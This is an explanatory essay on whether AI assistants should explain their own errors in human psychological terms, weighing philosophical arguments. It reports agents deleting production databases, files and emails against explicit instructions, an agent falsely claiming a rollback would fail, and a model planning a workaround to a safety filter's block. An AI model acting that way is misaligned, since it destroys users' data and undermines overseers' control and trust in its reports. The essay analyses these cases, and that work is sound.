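# Should AI Assistants Describe Their Own Mistakes in Human Psychological Terms?

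## What happens when an assistant explains its own mistake

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a document. An assistant that can also act, by running commands, editing files or sending email, is usually called an agent. When people ask an assistant why it made a mistake, the answer often sounds like one a colleague would give: the assistant "forgot", "misremembered", "panicked" or "lied". Researchers, developers and users disagree about whether assistants should describe their mistakes this way. Attributing human qualities to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism, and much of the disagreement is about what harm, if any, it does here.

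### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live company database, with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, during a code freeze and despite explicit orders to change nothing without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had really deleted everything without permission during the freeze, and it said yes and listed its offences. When he pressed for reasons, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Fortune (2025) adds the supposed trigger, "empty queries", presumably database searches that returned nothing. Lemkin later recovered the data by hand, although the agent had told him that a rollback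 would not work.

The second case is from April 24, 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes safely, when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The command deleted the live database, which was in the same storage, and the backups, all in nine seconds. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and the founder, Jer Crane, confirmed on April 27 that the data was back, according to Farrant in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.

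Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and then, "I guessed instead of verifying." Crane called this text "a written confession" in a post about the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

In later incidents, assistants described similar mistakes in quite different words. In September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, and its words became the title of Fadilpašić (2026), *I broke something*. An agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's profile directory and wrote "Sorry, typo" (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). An assistant told a law professor who had lost a year of lecture notes, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI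 tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Journalists pick the most quotable lines, so these cases show that assistants talk this way but not how often.

### Where the explanation comes from

A language model produces a reply using its weights, the numbers fixed in training that hold what it has learned, and its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the results of any tools it has used, such as the output of a command. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next.

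In rough outline, the software added Crane's question to the end of the session so far, which included the rules, the commands and whatever Railway had sent back, and passed all of this to the model. The model then generated an answer a word or a piece of a word at a time, as it had generated the delete command. The explanation was new text written after the event. The model did not retrieve it from a stored record of its motives, because no such record exists.

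*ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, goes further, arguing that when a chatbot apologizes, "it's not consulting any data or conversational log" and is only improvising on what the user has just typed. That is right for the post's own example, a new chat with no history, but too strong for an agent in the middle of a session, because its context window contains the session's history. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reprints a longer version of the PocketOS reply, in which the agent repeats what appear to be its own instructions ("NEVER F*CKING GUESS!"). A model can copy such text from its context. The reply could therefore draw on a record of what the agent did, but that record contains much less about why the agent did it.

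Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and sometimes that reasoning is still in the context window when the user asks what went wrong. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the window by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but strips it out on earlier Opus and Sonnet models and all Haiku models. Developers can also remove the reasoning, and Anthropic says the request still goes through without it. The PocketOS agent ran on Opus 4.6, so it could have had its earlier reasoning available if Cursor had not removed it. Even complete written reasoning might leave out the real cause of a mistake. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it names what actually produced the output and does not merely sound plausible.

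None of this yet explains why an assistant would say it "panicked" instead of reporting an error code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, offers an answer. In the first phase of training, a model learns to continue documents of every kind, including novels and forum arguments, and to do that well it has to model the people in them. A second phase refines one character, called the Assistant, and this character's lines are the replies that users read. Many of the characters the model has learned from are human, and a human questioned by a client after destroying the client's database will typically apologize and give a human reason, such as panic.

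Marks and colleagues' oddest piece of evidence is that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro and making errors in handling it, such as failing to copy out a number that had wrapped at the edge of the screen. The model had no MacBook and had made up the kind of slip that people make. They also mention a case that points the other way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and those expressions appeared to go along with worse reasoning and decisions. Emotional language can therefore track something about how a model is performing, at least when it appears during the task. Replit's agent said it had "panicked" afterwards, when it was questioned. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

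### What drops out of the window, and what stays

Context windows are large (up to a million tokens in Anthropic's recent models, where a token is a word or part of one), but an agent that works for hours can still fill one. The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. *Compaction*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing software, describes several methods for long-running agents, including one that uses versions OpenAI and Anthropic have built into their own services. Summaries can leave out details that matter, so Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarizing instructions "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs".

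In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw that she had connected to her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. That had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. It then deleted more than 200 emails while she typed messages telling it to stop.

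Afterwards Yue reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act without approval, and asked whether it remembered. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If Yue is right about the compaction, this reply is strange, because the instruction had gone from the context window before the deletions. It was back in the window when the agent answered, if only because her question restated it, and the agent could have produced the reply from that question alone.

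According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent then wrote a new rule into its memory against carrying out such bulk operations on its own authority. Memory here means notes that the software saves outside the context window and puts back into it in later sessions, without changing the model's weights. An assistant's promise to do better next time can affect later sessions only if the software carries over a note like this, or if the developer changes the model or the tools around it.

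The application also keeps a log of which commands the agent ran and what they returned, and its contents often differ from those of the context window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how a developer can have old tool results cleared before the text reaches the model, while the application "maintains the full, unmodified conversation history". A user may therefore have a record of every command while the assistant answers questions about those commands from an abridged copy.

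### Three ways to describe one error

Psychological wording describes a mistake in terms of human mental states or acts, such as "I forgot", "I panicked", or "I lied". Mechanistic wording describes the computing process behind the mistake, as in "the instruction was no longer in my context window". A record-based report describes what the assistant did and said, which someone can check against the logs or the conversation, without giving an inner cause. The versions below put one sentence from the PocketOS reply in each of these three forms. Only the first is the agent's own wording, slightly shortened; the other two are illustrations.

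| Wording | The sentence | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | "I guessed that deleting a staging volume … would be scoped to staging only." | Evidence of what the model was representing when it issued the command |
| Mechanistic | "Nothing in my context window showed that the live system used this volume, and my training made a delete command a likely next step after a credential error." | The full contents of the window at that moment, and an analysis of the model's internal workings |
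| Record-based | "I sent Railway one command to delete this volume, with a key from an unrelated file. I ran no check on what else used the volume, and you had not asked for a deletion." | The session log and Railway's records |

The mechanistic sentence sounds the most rigorous, but it may be the hardest of the three to establish. It can also be wrong. "The safety rule had dropped out of my context window" would fit the case of Yue's inbox, but it is probably false for PocketOS, since the agent could reproduce its rules when Crane asked, and standing instructions are normally sent with every request. Technical vocabulary doesn't rule out play-acting either. Scientific American quotes Claude denying that it "remembers" earlier parts of a chat and saying instead that "the entire conversation exists in my current moment of awareness". The first part of that fairly describes a context window,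 but "awareness" goes beyond it. In the same article, Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, cautions that the model's picture of itself draws on science fiction.

Real replies mix record-based reports with psychological explanations. "I ran a destructive action without being asked", also from the PocketOS text, is a record-based report that can be checked against the log. "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" is psychological. Both begin with "I", so the pronoun doesn't distinguish them. "Sorry, typo" is harder to classify. It is false if it means that the assistant's fingers slipped, but a log could confirm it if it means that the command contained the wrong characters.

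### Talk about assistants and talk by assistants

People often argue about two questions here as if they were one. The first is how people should talk about AI errors. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware story on Replit asked how an AI could "panic", and whether "bugs" was not still the right word. On a FreeBSD forum that discussed Crane's post, one member objected that the agent had not confessed to anything, any more than a tarot deck could. Another replied that "confess" was correct enough if it meant that the program, after a complicated random process, had listed the rules it broke. The software developer Simon Willison had taken a side in a similar quarrel in 2023, when he argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that the public needed a blunt warning more than a debate about linguistics.

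The second question is how the assistant should talk about its own errors, and answering the first does not settle it. Willison's "lie" is an outsider's warning, and it works if it makes people careful, whatever goes on inside the model. "I panicked" is a self-report, as is anything else a model outputs about its own actions, states or reasons. If a person said it after making a mistake, it would be testimony from the only witness, and a user may well hear the assistant's statement that way. One can therefore consistently be relaxed about journalists writing that a chatbot lied and stricter about a chatbot reporting its own panic. Developers can also shape an assistant's vocabulary through training and standing instructions, whereas nobody can set the general public's.

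On the assistant's own wording, the disagreement comes down to four points.

1. Whether the words are true. Yue's agent had an instruction and then, by her account, lost it, which makes "forgot" look fairly apt. For "panicked" in the Replit case the main evidence is the agent's own sentence.
2. Whether a model can know why it erred. If it can't, then swapping psychological words for mechanistic ones only changes the style of the guess.
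3. What the wording does to trust and to checking. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it. Perhaps a humanlike apology makes people less inclined to do that, or perhaps it puts them on their guard.
4. Who ends up with the blame. Crane published the agent's confession and still held the vendors responsible. The writer at Gizmodo had a different reaction: a confession that forceful would make the writer worry that the mistake had been the user's own.

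## The case for avoiding psychological words

Programmers were arguing about this kind of language long before programs could describe their own mistakes. In 1988 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, asked his colleagues to call bugs errors. He argued that "error" puts the blame on the programmer who made it, while "bug" suggests a creature that "maliciously sneaked in while the programmer was not looking". He also thought the change raised people's standards, because a program with one bug used to count as almost correct, but a program with an error is just wrong.

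Dijkstra wanted to ban all anthropomorphic talk about programs, with fines of a quarter for undergraduates and five dollars for professors. He had seen programs described as "wanting", "knowing" and "believing" things, and thought the wording had caused avoidable confusion each time. People expect small changes to have small effects, because they themselves work that way, but in a digital machine a change to one bit can alter everything. Thinking of a program as a person also leads people to picture it acting step by step, when they could be proving things about its text. Dijkstra illustrated this with a chessboard that has two opposite corners cut off. Thirty-one dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, because each domino covers one white square and one black one, and the missing corners are the same colour. This proof makes it unnecessary to try every arrangement, which would take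 far too long.

Only part of Dijkstra's argument applies to language models. Nobody wrote a model's weights line by line, so a wrong answer often isn't the result of a programmer's mistake, and nobody can prove from the weights that an agent will never delete a database. To learn what an agent does, people have to watch its behaviour, which Dijkstra told students to ignore. His warning about small changes applies better. A human assistant who had followed Summer Yue's instruction on a small inbox would probably have followed it on a bigger one too, if a little more sloppily. By her account, the agent lost the instruction entirely during compaction. A user who hears "I forgot" may think a reminder will fix the problem, but the instruction needs to be somewhere that compaction can't remove it.

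### Three ways a metaphor can fail

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in more detail against three words for chatbots' factual mistakes: "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit". The version published in the journal *Synthese* in 2026 names only hallucinating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry focus on how people talk about chatbots and say little about how chatbots talk about themselves, beyond a footnote observing that a chatbot's "apologies" strengthen the impression that it is invested in the truth.

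They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. A metaphor matches things in a familiar domain, the source, with things in another domain, the target, so that knowing the first helps people understand the second. "I'm a little rusty today" works because people know what rust does to machines. Pantsar and Fabry add three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

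- The source and the target are too unlike. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that a snake can kill you.
- Nobody knows a workable way of matching the parts of one with the parts of the other. Their example is "mathematics is poetry".
- The source is itself unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because religions disagree about hell and most people understand life better.

They argue that "hallucinate" fails in all three ways. A hallucination is a conscious perceptual experience with no outside stimulus, and there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. The parts don't match up either, since hallucinating happens in perception, while a chatbot's false sentence is language production, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action. And researchers don't agree on what hallucinations are beyond a basic definition.

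In 2023, the technology site Ars Technica proposed "confabulate" as the replacement. In human psychology, the word roughly means filling a gap in memory with something convincing, without intending to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry object that researchers use it in several senses. They argue that narrowing it to memory doesn't help, because a person who confabulates in that sense seems to remember an episode from their own past, and chatbots have no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of events that matter to them, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

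This reply is persuasive for made-up dates and citations, but less so for an agent explaining itself. When Jer Crane questioned the PocketOS agent, it did have a past of a kind, the session in its context window. Psychologists also speak of confabulation when healthy people in experiments give sincere but badly supported reasons for their own decisions. So if assistants' explanations of their mistakes turn out to be invented, "confabulate" may fit those explanations better than it fits the mistakes.

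### "Bullshit" as the accurate word

Some philosophers agree that "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are poor terms and propose "bullshit" instead, in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and hides that indifference. Defenders of the word call speech produced without concern for its truth "hard bullshit" if the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and "soft bullshit" if he doesn't.

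"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit, whether or not they have intentions. A chatbot without intentions doesn't intend to tell the truth. If a chatbot does have intentions, they come from its design, and its developers built it to write convincing text. In both cases it is indifferent to truth but still produces sentences that look like claims.

The argument for hard bullshit relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will do. On this view, a chatbot is trying to pass for an ordinary conversational partner, and so it deceives people about what it is trying to do. Defenders also argue that the word "bullshit" has a practical advantage, because it makes people wary even of a chatbot's correct answers. People who think the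 chatbot hallucinates may instead try to correct what it "sees", for example by connecting it to a database.

Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit requires a speaker who is engaged in something and has an agenda. They also object that defenders of the hard bullshit view conflate a chatbot having intentions with people ascribing intentions to it, and the chatbot with its developers. The second reply seems right, but the first is weaker, because the definition of soft bullshit only requires that an intention be missing, and a thing with no agenda meets that condition trivially. Pantsar and Fabry's own account of training suggests a better objection. Developers fine-tune chatbots on human feedback, partly to make their answers factually correct. This makes a chatbot's output depend on the truth more than a bullshitter's does, even though it doesn't make the chatbot care about anything.

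"Bullshit" would be a poor word for an assistant to use about itself, even if it describes the behavior well, because "I was bullshitting" is a claim about an inner attitude, just as "I panicked" is. The word works best when people use it about a machine, as does "lie" in Simon Willison's warning about ChatGPT.

### From talk about chatbots to self-report

Pantsar and Fabry recommend using dull adjectives such as "inaccurate" and "wrong" instead of looking for a better metaphor. They consider two objections.

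Critics of psychological language give four answers to the objection that this is only a matter of words and that a metaphor which helps some people does no harm. First, the people who argue over these metaphors evidently think the choice matters, since each camp attacks the other camps' words. Second, metaphors shape how researchers approach a new subject, so a bad one can hide what needs explaining. Third, some readers will take the metaphor literally. Hardly anyone believes that a thermostat has desires, but people may be less sure about a chatbot. Fourth, people who get used to such talk may gradually understand less clearly how humans and machines differ.

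The other objection to Pantsar and Fabry is that they hold everyday words to a scientific standard. Ordinary people who say that a chatbot hallucinates have no theory of perception in mind. Pantsar and Fabry answer that researchers should use the precise concept where there is one, and that ordinary people don't share a single concept anyway. They cite work showing that people differ in how they understand even "pain" and "lying". But people can still usefully say that a politician lied, so this variation doesn't make a word useless.

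When the assistant is the one talking, the argument about research mostly doesn't apply, since Crane was not doing cognitive science. The worry about literal readings becomes stronger, because a journalist who writes that a chatbot "hallucinated" can add quotation marks or a sentence of explanation, whereas an assistant's "I panicked" comes with no such signal.

The three tests also apply to "panicked". Human panic involves fear, a racing heart and narrowed attention, and nobody has shown that Replit's agent had anything like the first two. Gemini's Pokémon games suggest that a model can show something partly like narrowed attention, but they are not evidence that "panicked" was accurate for the Replit agent, which used the word only afterwards.

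The dull adjectives don't carry over so easily, because calling an answer "wrong" or a deletion "unauthorized" doesn't explain to a user why it happened. An assistant that used only Pantsar and Fabry's vocabulary would report what it had done but would often have to leave the cause open. Supporters of their position can accept that. It amounts to preferring a record-based report, and leaving the cause open is honest whenever the cause is unknown.

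### Can a chatbot apologize?

Many explanations of mistakes include an apology, but *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that no chatbot can really apologize. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by writing that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot couldn't check this in the new conversation, but it said it was really sorry and added, "Your trust is important to me." In another example, a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, and Gemini replied, "It was a subconscious bias on my part."

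Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, which include accepting responsibility, naming the moral principle that the wrong violated, feeling appropriate emotions and committing to reform. At the other end is the recorded apology for the delay that a bank plays to callers on hold. Chatbots' apologies are wordier than the recording, but Magnus and colleagues think they have hardly more of the features on Smith's list. Because many real apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, Magnus and colleagues need more than this comparison, and they give two further arguments.

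The first argument is about language. On a common view, sincerely asserting something requires believing it and intending to communicate it. Whether chatbots have beliefs is disputed. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the models probably have states that are at least somewhat belief-like. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have beliefs, but argue that they couldn't apologize even if they did. On their account, saying "I apologize" is an act, like an umpire's call, and it requires the right standing as well as attitudes about oneself. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, but repeating the sentence wouldn't give you a belief about yourself. They argue that a chatbot produces "I" because its training text was full of it.

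The second argument is moral. Apologies repair relationships, and accepting one means treating the other party as accountable and able to make a credible promise to do better. On this account, a chatbot can't make plans or keep up a long relationship, and many chatbots carry nothing over between conversations. Any later improvement in its performance doesn't come from a change of heart. It will also apologize to anyone who complains, whether or not it did anything wrong, and if a person did that, others would soon stop taking their apologies seriously.

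Part of the moral argument is a little dated. Yue's agent saved a rule to its memory, which is a real change that a user could check by opening the file. An agent that says "I have added this rule to my notes" is telling the user what it has changed, which is one purpose of an apology, without implying that it feels remorse.

### Why pretending helps with claims but not with remorse

Someone might answer that users can pretend the psychological words are true without taking them literally. Magnus and colleagues take this answer seriously and use a distinction from the philosopher Kendall Walton to say where it works. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you both go along with the fiction of a hunter in the sky, but you care about the stars. A child who pretends a couch is a fire truck cares about the truck, and could have used a bathtub instead.

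Treating a chatbot's statements as assertions means pretending that someone is telling you something, but it gives you a claim about the world that you can check. If you treat its apology as an apology, the pretence only gives you more fiction about the chatbot, in which it has regrets and intentions.

The distinction also applies to the sentences in an assistant's explanation, although Magnus and colleagues don't use it that way. "I sent Railway one command to delete this volume" belongs in the same group as Orion, because readers can check it against a log whatever they pretend about the speaker. "I panicked" refers only to the speaker's supposed inner life. "I forgot" could belong to either group. If an assistant wrote it only when an instruction had dropped out of its context window, users could learn from it to restate the instruction.

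Magnus and colleagues concede something similar about apologies. A chatbot might apologize more profusely for graver mistakes, and not at all when it had made none, so users could tell from its apologies how serious the situation was. They can also imagine a better chatbot credibly signalling that it will avoid similar errors, or warning users off tasks it can't do reliably. They think the balance could come to favour elaborate apologies, depending on how the technology develops and how savvy users are.

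In recent cases, nobody could have judged the size of the loss from the agent's tone. One agent wiped a developer's whole profile directory and wrote "Sorry, typo", while the PocketOS agent berated itself at length over data that Crane got back within days. These were different systems, so the comparison is loose. It's also unclear why an agent should express remorse to convey how serious a loss is. "This deleted the backups too, and I don't know whether anyone can restore them" conveys that better than "deeply sorry". The case for apologizing would then have to rest on how apologies affect users, and experiments have found that users do respond to them.

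Plain factual wording has a difficulty too. According to Löhr in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, assertions always create commitments, just as promises do, although Magnus and colleagues treat assertions as fairly harmless. A person who tells you that the backups are safe has to answer for it if they aren't. When an assistant makes a false assertion, as Replit's agent did when it said that a rollback wouldn't work, there is no such person to answer for it. Factual wording doesn't solve this problem, but it at least gives the user something to check.

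### A played character, and the word "I"

Magnus and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's remark that "in their very nature, such systems are fundamentally not like ourselves". In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a different way of handling the pretence, which is to think of a chatbot as playing a role. Observers can then keep using everyday psychological words if they remember that the words describe the part. They can say that the character panicked, as they might say of Macbeth, without believing anything about the actor's own state. The Anthropic researchers similarly describe the Assistant as a character that training selects.

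Shanahan's view is therefore milder than Dijkstra's or Pantsar and Fabry's about how people talk, but if anything harsher about self-reports. If "I panicked" is a line that suits the character, it is no evidence of what made the software delete a database, which is what Jason Lemkin needed to know. Magnus and colleagues add that most people use assistants to ask about real things, not as a game. Even Replika, whose companion chatbots look most like role play, advertises "the AI companion who cares", which invites people to forget that the chatbot is playing a role.

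The most drastic remedy is to stop assistants from using "I". Magnus and colleagues mention the idea but say there may be usability reasons to keep the pronoun. Cooperman (2026) supports it without reservation in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, calling "I" "the letter that turns a search for information into a relationship". When she put the proposal to ChatGPT, it replied that "I don't know" would have to become "This language model cannot answer that". She suggested leaving the speaker out, as in "Try another approach" or "Could you please rephrase that", and ChatGPT then said such answers were more precise. This is weak evidence, since chatbots often change their answers when a user pushes, but her rewordings do show that dropping "I" needn't be clumsy. ChatGPT also said people might anthropomorphize the system just as much without the pronoun, and Cooperman has no data against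 that.

When an assistant explains a mistake, most of the trouble is in the verb, and avoiding the pronoun "I" looks like the wrong fix. "Sorry, typo" is as humanlike as anything in these cases, even without an "I". And in a record-based report such as "I ran a destructive action without being asked", leaving out the subject would hide who ran the action, when the candidates include the agent, the user and the hosting company. "The agent ran" would solve that but sound somewhat stiff.

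### Borrowed words and stock phrases

Another difficulty for the case against psychological words is that many of them are already technical terms in AI. Language models have an "attention" mechanism, agents have "memory", and neural networks consist of artificial "neurons" and "learn". Pantsar and Fabry themselves use "self-attention" to explain chatbots. They cite Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre's warning that AI research and brain science have borrowed so many of each other's terms that the result can be a "conceptual mess". But they don't object to metaphors in principle, and say that each one has to be justified.

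"Attention" is acceptable because engineers gave it an exact meaning. It names a calculation that determines how much each piece of the text counts when the model processes another piece, and nobody who knows this thinks the model is concentrating. "Memory", for an agent like Yue's, means a file of notes. A developer could define "forgot" just as exactly, by letting an assistant write it only when an instruction is no longer in the context window. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI even defined "hallucinate", as producing content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources, but conceded in a footnote that the word might mislead people about how the model works. Nobody has a definition for "panicked". Even when a word has been defined, most users never see the definition, which is a serious objection to "forgot" in a chat window and a much weaker one in a manual.

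The reformers don't agree on the replacement either. Dijkstra wanted "error" because it is blunt and implies that someone caused the problem. Pantsar and Fabry use "mistake" throughout, but when they compare the terms programmers use, they find "error" misleading for a system that was bound to get some things wrong, and suggest "issue". Dijkstra would surely have objected, because "issue" suggests a problem that arose without anyone in particular causing it, which was his complaint about "bug".

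Their own explanation of why chatbots go wrong has a similar weakness. They write that training and fine-tuning have probably failed to capture the patterns that accurate answers need. This is fair as a general description, but as an assistant's reply to "why did you do that?" it would explain almost nothing, because it applies to every mistake the assistant could make and the same process also produces its correct answers. An assistant that says "my responses are based on patterns in my training data" after each failure is giving a mechanistic version of the bank's recorded apology. That sounds more sober than "I panicked" and may be truer, but an explanation of one error has to mention something that was different about that case. The PocketOS agent had used a key from an unrelated file, which Crane could look up, whereas a remark about training data would have given him nothing to act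 on.

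## The case for using ordinary psychological words

Defenders of psychological words think people can often learn something useful from them, and one can agree without believing that a chatbot has a mind like a person's. Some argue that "believed" and "wanted" help people predict what a system will do next. Others argue that people understand psychological explanations better than any other kind, or that language models contain states that at least some of these words can refer to.

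### What "it believed" predicts

The argument from prediction rests on Dennett's intentional stance, one of three ways he described to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, you reason from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, you assume that it works as its makers intended, as you do when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. In the intentional stance, you work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it wants, then expect it to act rationally on both. Dennett's standard case is a chess computer. A player who assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen can often guess its next move, whereas nobody could play against it by tracing its electrical currents.

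Dennett thought that predictive success was enough to justify describing a system in psychological terms. A system is a believer, in the only sense he recognized, if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations and no simpler description does as well. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because "it switches on below 19 degrees" already describes everything it does.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clear out old test data, and it overwrites a live customer file in a folder named "test". Someone who reads the session concludes, "It believed the file was a test copy." If the agent was also trying to do what the user asked, we can predict that it would probably have overwritten the other files in that folder too, and that its summary would list the customer file as test data. We can also predict that if the folder had been named "live", the agent would have left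 the file alone or asked. The explanation "given these weights and this text, the overwrite command was a likely continuation" is true, but it covers only that exact text. Somebody would have to run the model again to find out what a different folder name would have changed.

Different psychological explanations of the same overwriting call for different fixes. If the agent believed the file was not live, the developer should rename some folders to make the labels clearer. If it knew the file was live and wanted to finish anyway, a clearer label would not have helped, and the developer should take away its permission to overwrite files.

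A developer can test which account is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a suitable procedure, in which researchers cut transcripts of real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue from there. Repeating this with the folder renamed would show whether the name had mattered. Without such a test, one overwritten file is weak evidence for any particular belief.

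Even researchers with good access to a model sometimes can't tell which everyday description fits. In another session that Anthropic describes, a safety filter stopped an early version of the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it at launch. As it wrote the plan, internal patterns that the researchers associate with evasion and rule-breaking were active. A different tool for reading the model's internals indicated that it was treating the workaround as legitimate. There was therefore some support for both "it knew it was breaking a rule" and "it thought this was allowed."

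Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, objects more generally that the intentional stance assumes a rational agent, but nobody has defined "rational" firmly enough, and people often explain irrational behaviour by supposing an odd desire or a weak grasp of probability. He adds that current AI systems depart from even a weak notion of rationality. Predictions based on an agent's supposed beliefs can also fail suddenly. Saying that Summer Yue's agent believed she wanted to approve every deletion would have fitted its behaviour only until compaction. Dennett himself accepted that the intentional stance stops working when a system breaks down, and that people then have to look at how it is built. Psychological words are therefore most useful for mistakes that made sense given the information the agent had, and much less useful for breakdowns.

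### Explaining behaviour the way people do

An explanation also has to make sense to the person who asked for it. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, when people explain everyday behaviour, they first sort it into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a stumble or a sneeze, by naming a cause, and intentional behaviour by giving reasons, which are the beliefs and desires the person acted on. For example, they might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. They may also mention where those reasons came from or what allowed the action to succeed.

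In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that autonomous systems should explain their behavior the way people do. Once people regard a system as an intentional agent, they wrote in a passage that Páez quotes, they "will apply the human conceptual framework of behavior explanation" to it. If an assistant talks about probabilities, its users have to translate that into psychological terms themselves, and they may get it wrong. OpenAI similarly defends using "think" and "remember" because nontechnical people can understand them.

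*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) turns Malle's categories into a checklist for explanations of AI, using the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. The table sets out the parts of that example, and the right-hand column applies the same scheme to the PocketOS deletion.

| Part of the explanation | Self-driving car | PocketOS |
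|---|---|---|
| How the system represented its situation | It took the speed limit to be 50 km/h | By its own account, it guessed that the deletion would affect staging only |
| What led it to represent things that way | A 20 km/h sign, and debris covering the camera | Perhaps the fact that it was working in the staging environment |
| What else contributed to the outcome | An unseen bump in the road | The live database and the backups were in the same storage |

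Jacovi and colleagues warn that when an explanation leaves out one of these parts, listeners may fill it in incorrectly. "I guessed" fills only the first row. A user who hears only that might conclude that the agent is generally reckless, and never learn that the backups were in the same place as the data. But the two lower rows are mostly facts that someone can look up, so the checklist supports adding a report based on records at least as much as it supports the psychological sentence itself.

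Their standard for success is also looser than someone whose database had been deleted would want. They count an explanation as successful if it leaves the listener with a picture that later observations don't contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't required, partly because an explanation probably can't be both readable and completely faithful. They set aside whether people are right to attribute mental states to AI. They expect listeners to keep asking questions and to revise the picture when something contradicts it, but a false story about a rare mistake could go uncontradicted for months, until the agent made the mistake again.

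There is some direct evidence that people expect robots to explain their actions in psychological terms. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a Toyota machine with a gripper to a lifelike android. Participants wrote the explanations they would expect from the robot for ten of its actions. Most of the 1,800 answers referred to mental capacities, whichever robot people saw, and the share was higher when the robot looked more human. People mainly mentioned perceiving, wanting and thinking, and seldom mentioned feelings.

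This is weaker support for psychological words than it looks, because the study counted explanations as referring to mental capacities even when they contained no psychological word. "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it expresses a desire. People can evidently give a reason without a verb like "believed", and so can an assistant. "The folder was named 'test'" explains why the agent overwrote the file, and the user can check the name. The robots in the study had also done ordinary chores rather than made mistakes. So the results favour explanations that give reasons, but offer little support for "I panicked".

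Developers may want different explanations from those other users want. Jacovi and colleagues cite research on legal settings in which more knowledgeable people, compared with less knowledgeable people, found objective evidence more explanatory relative to a statement of someone's state of mind.

### States that work somewhat like beliefs

Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that "believed" may be more than a convenient fiction when applied to chatbots. If it were only a fiction, an assistant that used the word about itself would be saying something useful but untrue. Williams and Bayne call the models' states only somewhat belief-like because they think belief comes in degrees, as walking does for a child who can manage a few hesitant steps.

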